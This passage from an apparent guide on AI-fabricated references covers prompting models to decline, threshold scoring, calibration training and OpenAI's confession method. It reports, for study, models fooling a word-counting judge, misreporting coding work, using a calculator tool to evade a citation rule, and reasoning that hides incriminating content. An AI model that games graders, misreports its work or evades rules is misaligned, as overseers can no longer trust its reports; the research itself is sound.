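1. Search for a short, distinctive phrase such as "defend to the death", because the rest of the wording often changes.
2. Look in digitised books and newspapers, and start with the oldest result. Open the scanned page and check its date, since catalogues sometimes get dates wrong.
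3. Compare that date with the speaker's life. Voltaire died in 1778, but the earliest known appearance of the line is in Evelyn Beatrice Hall's book of 1906.
4. Follow any source that the old text gives. The trail should end at the speaker's own writing, a recording, or a report by somebody who was there.
5. Search in the speaker's language. If Voltaire had written the line, there should be a French original older than the English version.
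6. Read the surrounding passage. Hall put the line in quotation marks, and readers took her summary for Voltaire's own words.
7. Report the earliest appearance found, and leave open the possibility of an older one.

The many web pages that credit the line to Voltaire add no evidence, because a page that copied the attribution from another would look the same whether or not he said it. Two sources count as separate evidence only if each drew directly on the speaker or the original text.

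A language model has learned from the same pages, but it can still suggest variants of the wording and likely translations to search for.

### When there is no source text

When the system has good evidence of a person's view but no record of their words, it should paraphrase the view without quotation marks and cite the evidence. If an article reports that Okafor opposes long runs of night shifts, the system can report that too, but it can't invent a quotation from Okafor.

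Deleting the quotation marks from an invented quotation leaves a sentence that still credits the person with an opinion, which may also be invented. The system has to check the opinion against a source before it keeps the paraphrase.

If a model has no source for either the words or the view, it should decline to give a quotation. If it can fulfil only part of a request, it should supply only that part, so a user who asks for three quotations when the sources contain one should get one.

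## Getting a model to decline or to say that it is guessing

The easiest way to get fewer invented references is to tell the model it may decline to answer. In Naboulsi's experiment, an instruction to admit uncertainty cut fabrication by about three quarters on questions that had no answer. But DeepSeek-V3 guessed at Adam Kalai's birthday even when asked for it only "if you know".

### Permission to decline

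Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) also let 36 models decline in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. They told every model to answer only if it was confident, because declining was better than a wrong answer. The models had no search or other tools.

The models behaved very differently. One attempted only 42% of the questions, while every other model attempted at least 65%. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right. It was 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. They ran the questions only with the instruction, so we can't tell from these figures how much it changed any one model's behavior. But a user can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on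 another, so it's worth testing it first on a few papers the user knows and a few that don't exist.

The prompt "Give five references, but only if you are sure" contains two instructions that may conflict. Changing "five" to "up to five" removes the conflict. If the output format has a field for page numbers, the prompt should allow the model to leave it blank. In Niimi's test, GPT-4.1 often got the title and first author right but not the pages, so requiring a complete reference or none would lose correct information.

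### Charging for errors

An instruction to answer only when confident doesn't specify how confident. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding a threshold, t, to each test question and charging for errors accordingly:

> penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t)

A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. A model with a probability p of being right can expect p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) points from answering, which is more than 0 only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 90% suits someone who thinks a fake reference does nine times as much harm as a real one does good.

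The preprint proposes stating the threshold in the question as well as using it in the scoring. A single model can then adjust to the threshold, which the preprint calls behavioural calibration. If the threshold is hidden, a cautious model scores best when the penalty for wrong answers is high and a bold one scores best when it is low, so no model is best in general. A tester can check for behavioural calibration by asking the same questions at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The model should answer fewer questions each time, and no more than 50%, 25% and 10% of its answers, respectively, should be wrong. It never has to state a percentage, so users don't get answers such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

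AA-Omniscience appeared about two months after the preprint and cites it. Its main score is the number of right answers minus wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, equivalent to a threshold of 50%. This is lenient for references, since a model could gain points even if nearly half the references it supplied were fake. Even so, only three models scored above 0 at launch, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

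The idea has spread a little since then. By September 2026, *AA-Omniscience* was one of ten tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, so guessing can now lower a developer's score in a widely quoted ranking. The company's latest version of a legal test gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination. But the instruction that Jackson and colleagues describe has no numerical threshold, and the Intelligence Index also includes Humanity's Last Exam, which the preprint lists among the tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

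The top score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 at launch to 44 in September 2026, but this doesn't show that the new scoring made models more careful. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored higher than earlier models mainly because it got more questions right. Its score of 43 came from getting 67% of the questions right and about 24% wrong. That gives a hallucination rate of about 73%, which is between those of Grok 4 and GPT-5 ten months earlier.

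### Knowing more and declining more

The newest edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, leaves out questions that had become too easy. The table compares the highest-scoring model with the one that gave the most correct answers. Some figures are calculated from the published ones, and rounding affects the totals.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
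| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |
| Score | 54 | 46 |

Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon was much better at declining questions it would have got wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its score wasn't among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

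Earlier results show the same split. At launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Grok 4 had the most right answers, while Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for right answers and Grok 4.20 first for avoiding hallucination. In September, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate (1%), presumably because this tiny model declined to answer almost every question.

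A model with a low hallucination rate can still be wrong in most of the answers it gives. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so about 58% of its answers were wrong, ignoring partly right ones, compared with about 56% for GPT-5. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers in total, but the answers it did give were no more likely to be right.

AA-Omniscience tests general facts, not citations. Jackson and colleagues avoided questions that depend on publishing details or page numbers, except in fields such as law, where people need to know particular provisions. The difference seems to matter, because Haiku declined or only partly answered about 62% of their questions but declined only 14.9% of the requests for references in the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues. The comparison is rough, since the prompts and the subject both differed. Still, a good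 score on AA-Omniscience is weak evidence that a model will decline to invent a paper.

### Training on declining and on stated confidence

Training can make declining the default, so users don't have to ask for it. One method is to add refusals to the training examples. The developer asks the model for many references, several times each, and looks them up. For each one the model keeps getting wrong, the developer writes an example in which the assistant says it can't give a reliable reference.

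These examples have to suit the model being trained. Examples taken from a weaker model will teach it to decline to name papers that it knows, and examples from a stronger model will teach it to name papers that it can't recall. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucination at first but later increased it.

Another method is to use the threshold scoring as a reward during training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which is about when automatically checked rewards teach a model to bluff, cites several attempts to train models for truthfulness or calibration, including TruthRL.

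A developer can also have the model state its confidence that a reference is real and reward it for the accuracy of that confidence. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a real reference and 0 for a fake. If a reference has an 18% chance of being real, the average penalty is 0.67 for claiming 90% confidence, 0.18 for claiming 0%, and 0.15 for claiming 18%. Stating the true probability always gives the lowest average penalty. But the developer must also reward real references, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by writing obvious fakes and labelling each one 0%.

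Later training may undo some of this. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) describes models' disclosure of their own failures as unstable under reinforcement learning. However, it studied a controlled task and doesn't estimate how common the problem is in products.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the model answers as usual and then reports on its own answer. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this:

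1. The model answers the user.
2. A system message asks for a confession. In it, the model lists everything the answer should have achieved, assesses whether the answer did so, and adds any uncertainties or difficult judgments.
3. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

A model that cheated in its answer keeps whatever reward the answer got and earns more by admitting that it cheated. In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model printed a word count after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the length requirement.

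Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, training will favour fooling the judge. A separate judge scores the confession, and the model might fool that one half the time too. But a particular fault is easy to admit and the admission is easy to check, which should make an honest confession succeed more than half the time.

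OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. As training went on, the model's answers fooled the judge more often, but its confessions became more accurate.

#### What the figures show

OpenAI reports that, averaged over its tests, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of all answers. This figure depends on how often the model misbehaved as well as how often it confessed, so a model that misbehaved in 4.4% of its answers and never confessed would have the same figure.

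*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives more useful figures for the five tests of hallucination. The model hallucinated and confessed in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without confessing in 2.9%, so it confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. The paper's figures don't account for 4.7% of cases, but even if those were all unconfessed hallucinations, the model would still have confessed to 84%. In another 11% of all cases, the model confessed to a hallucination when there wasn't one, so about one in five of its confessions was false.

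Neither account mentions testing for invented references. The tests were also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so their hallucination rates don't apply to everyday use.

#### Whether confessions would catch an invented reference

The main difficulty is that a model can't report an error it has no information about. As VentureBeat explains, a model can't confess to a hallucination it believes. OpenAI found that this kind of confusion caused nearly all missed confessions, and it probably causes many invented references too.

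A model usually has the information it needs to report how it produced a reference. If it had no search tool, it can confess that it looked nothing up, whether or not the paper exists. Confessions should therefore be better at exposing behaviour failures than correctness failures. Such a confession would have been useful to the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*.

One critic of the method points out that a confession reporting no problems is as hard to check as the answer itself. The objection is serious for complicated tasks but less so for references, because a developer can give the judge access to a library catalogue to check whether each paper exists. The judge still couldn't easily check whether each paper supported the claim it was cited for.

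Confessions also report bad behaviour without preventing it. A fabricated reference stays in the answer unless the software requests a confession and acts on it, for example by withholding the answer or warning the user.

The model uses the same weights for its answers and its confessions, so training one could in theory affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training a small set of additional weights to produce the honest report. These weights are switched on only after the main answer is complete, so training them can't change the answer.

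### What developers ask for and what they measure

The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (May 2024), its written rules for how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By this ranking, giving a fake reference with a warning is better than presenting it confidently but worse than giving no reference. The ranking doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it answers, because the order would be the same whether a wrong answer lost 1 point or 9.

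Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Researchers turned the constitution into 205 testable rules and confirmed violations in about 15% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2% for Sonnet 4.6. They also used a second method to look for the violations that are easiest to trigger, and 72% of the violations it found in Sonnet 4.6 were fabricated claims.

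System cards now include several related tests. One, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), uses ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. On this test, Astra made substantially fewer errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. OpenAI doesn't give a separate error rate for references.

Another test is closer to a behaviour failure. OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the final message failed to say that search was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks that encouraged misreporting, Sol misreported its work four times as often as Astra. These ratios are encouraging, but a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. OpenAI ran both tests without its products'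 standard instructions against such deception, so users should see it less often.

The card also reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Finding no sign of fabrication in Astra's reasoning is therefore even weaker evidence that it fabricated nothing than it was for Sol.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for a behaviour it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which it had earlier found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. Models can respond to a rule about citing sources by evading it.

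Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a chapter on honesty, with tests on factual questions, questions in several languages and questions with false premises. The false-premise tests are the most relevant here, because a request for a paper that doesn't exist has a false premise. The card also has a case study on misrepresenting tool results.

### What declining costs

Suppose a user needs sources for 100 claims and can choose between two models with the same knowledge. The first declines 50 of the requests and gets 45 of the other 50 right. The second gives the same 50 answers, guesses at the remaining 50, and gets 9 of those guesses right.

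Suppose also that confirming a real reference takes two minutes, finding out that a reference is fake takes ten, and finding a source without help takes twenty.

| | Declines half | Always answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real references | 45 | 54 |
| Fake references | 5 | 46 |
| No reference | 50 | 0 |
| Total time for a user who checks everything | 20.7 hours | 24.8 hours |
| Share of fakes in the list of a user who checks nothing | 10% | 46% |

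The user who checks everything saves about four hours with the model that declines. The other model's guesses supply nine more real references, but exposing the 41 additional fakes takes more time than those references save. The result depends on how long it takes to expose a fake. If a program cuts that to two minutes, the model that always answers becomes the better choice, taking 18.7 hours compared with 20 for the model that declines.

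The threshold formula gives the same result. A right guess saves this user 18 minutes and a wrong one wastes ten, so a guess is worthwhile if it has at least a 36% chance of being right (10 ÷ 28). If a wrong guess wastes only two minutes, the threshold falls to 10% (2 ÷ 20), and a guess with an 18% chance of being right is worthwhile.

The user who checks nothing saves 20 minutes on each real reference but loses time later on each fake. If a fake eventually takes up an eight-hour working day, more than 96% of the references a model gives must be real for this user to save time overall. Even the model that declines half the time is too unreliable, because the user saves 15 hours on its 45 real references and loses 40 on its five fakes. With the other model, the user saves 18 hours and loses 368. The example also assumes that the cautious model fabricates only 10% of the references it gives.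 Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half the requests in the biomedical test, fabricated 21.3%.

Declining helps only if the model declines mostly when it would have been wrong. The common objection that declining merely makes a model less useful is true of a model that declines at random. In this example, such a model would give 27 real references and 23 fakes, which is half as many real references with the same 46% share of fakes. To check whether declining helps, a developer can ask for the references again and require an answer every time. If the model does no worse on the requests it had declined than on the others, its refusals did not help.

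A model that declines to give a citation can still suggest search terms or a database, or answer the question and label the answer as unsourced. It can also list its guesses, labeled as guesses, separately from the references it is confident about. Users could then search for the guesses and keep the few that turn out to be real. Some might copy the guesses without the labels, so this option is safer in a tool for librarians than in a general chatbot.

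### Sounding uncertain without being calibrated

Training may also teach a model to write cautious phrases without teaching it when they apply. A careless grader that prefers modest answers but doesn't look up the references will reward "you may want to verify this" whether or not the paper exists. The false confessions in OpenAI's tests show a similar problem.

Suppose a model gives 100 references, 60 of which are real, and marks 40 of the 100 as uncertain. If 60% of the marked references and 60% of the unmarked ones are real, the marks contain no information. If 15% of the marked references and 90% of the unmarked ones are real, the marks are very useful. The answers could read the same in both cases, so you have to check the references to find out whether the model is calibrated.

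A model's confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help the user decide which references to check first. For example, a model that labels every reference "18% likely" to be real is calibrated if 18% of them are real, but the user can't tell them apart by their scores.

It is often better for the model to leave out details it is unsure of than to hedge them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* contrasts a wrong birthday, "September 30", with "Sometime in autumn", which is less specific but true. For a reference, the equivalent might be "a paper by Okafor on dosing errors at night, probably from the 2010s". A user can search from that description and is unlikely to paste it into a reference list by mistake.
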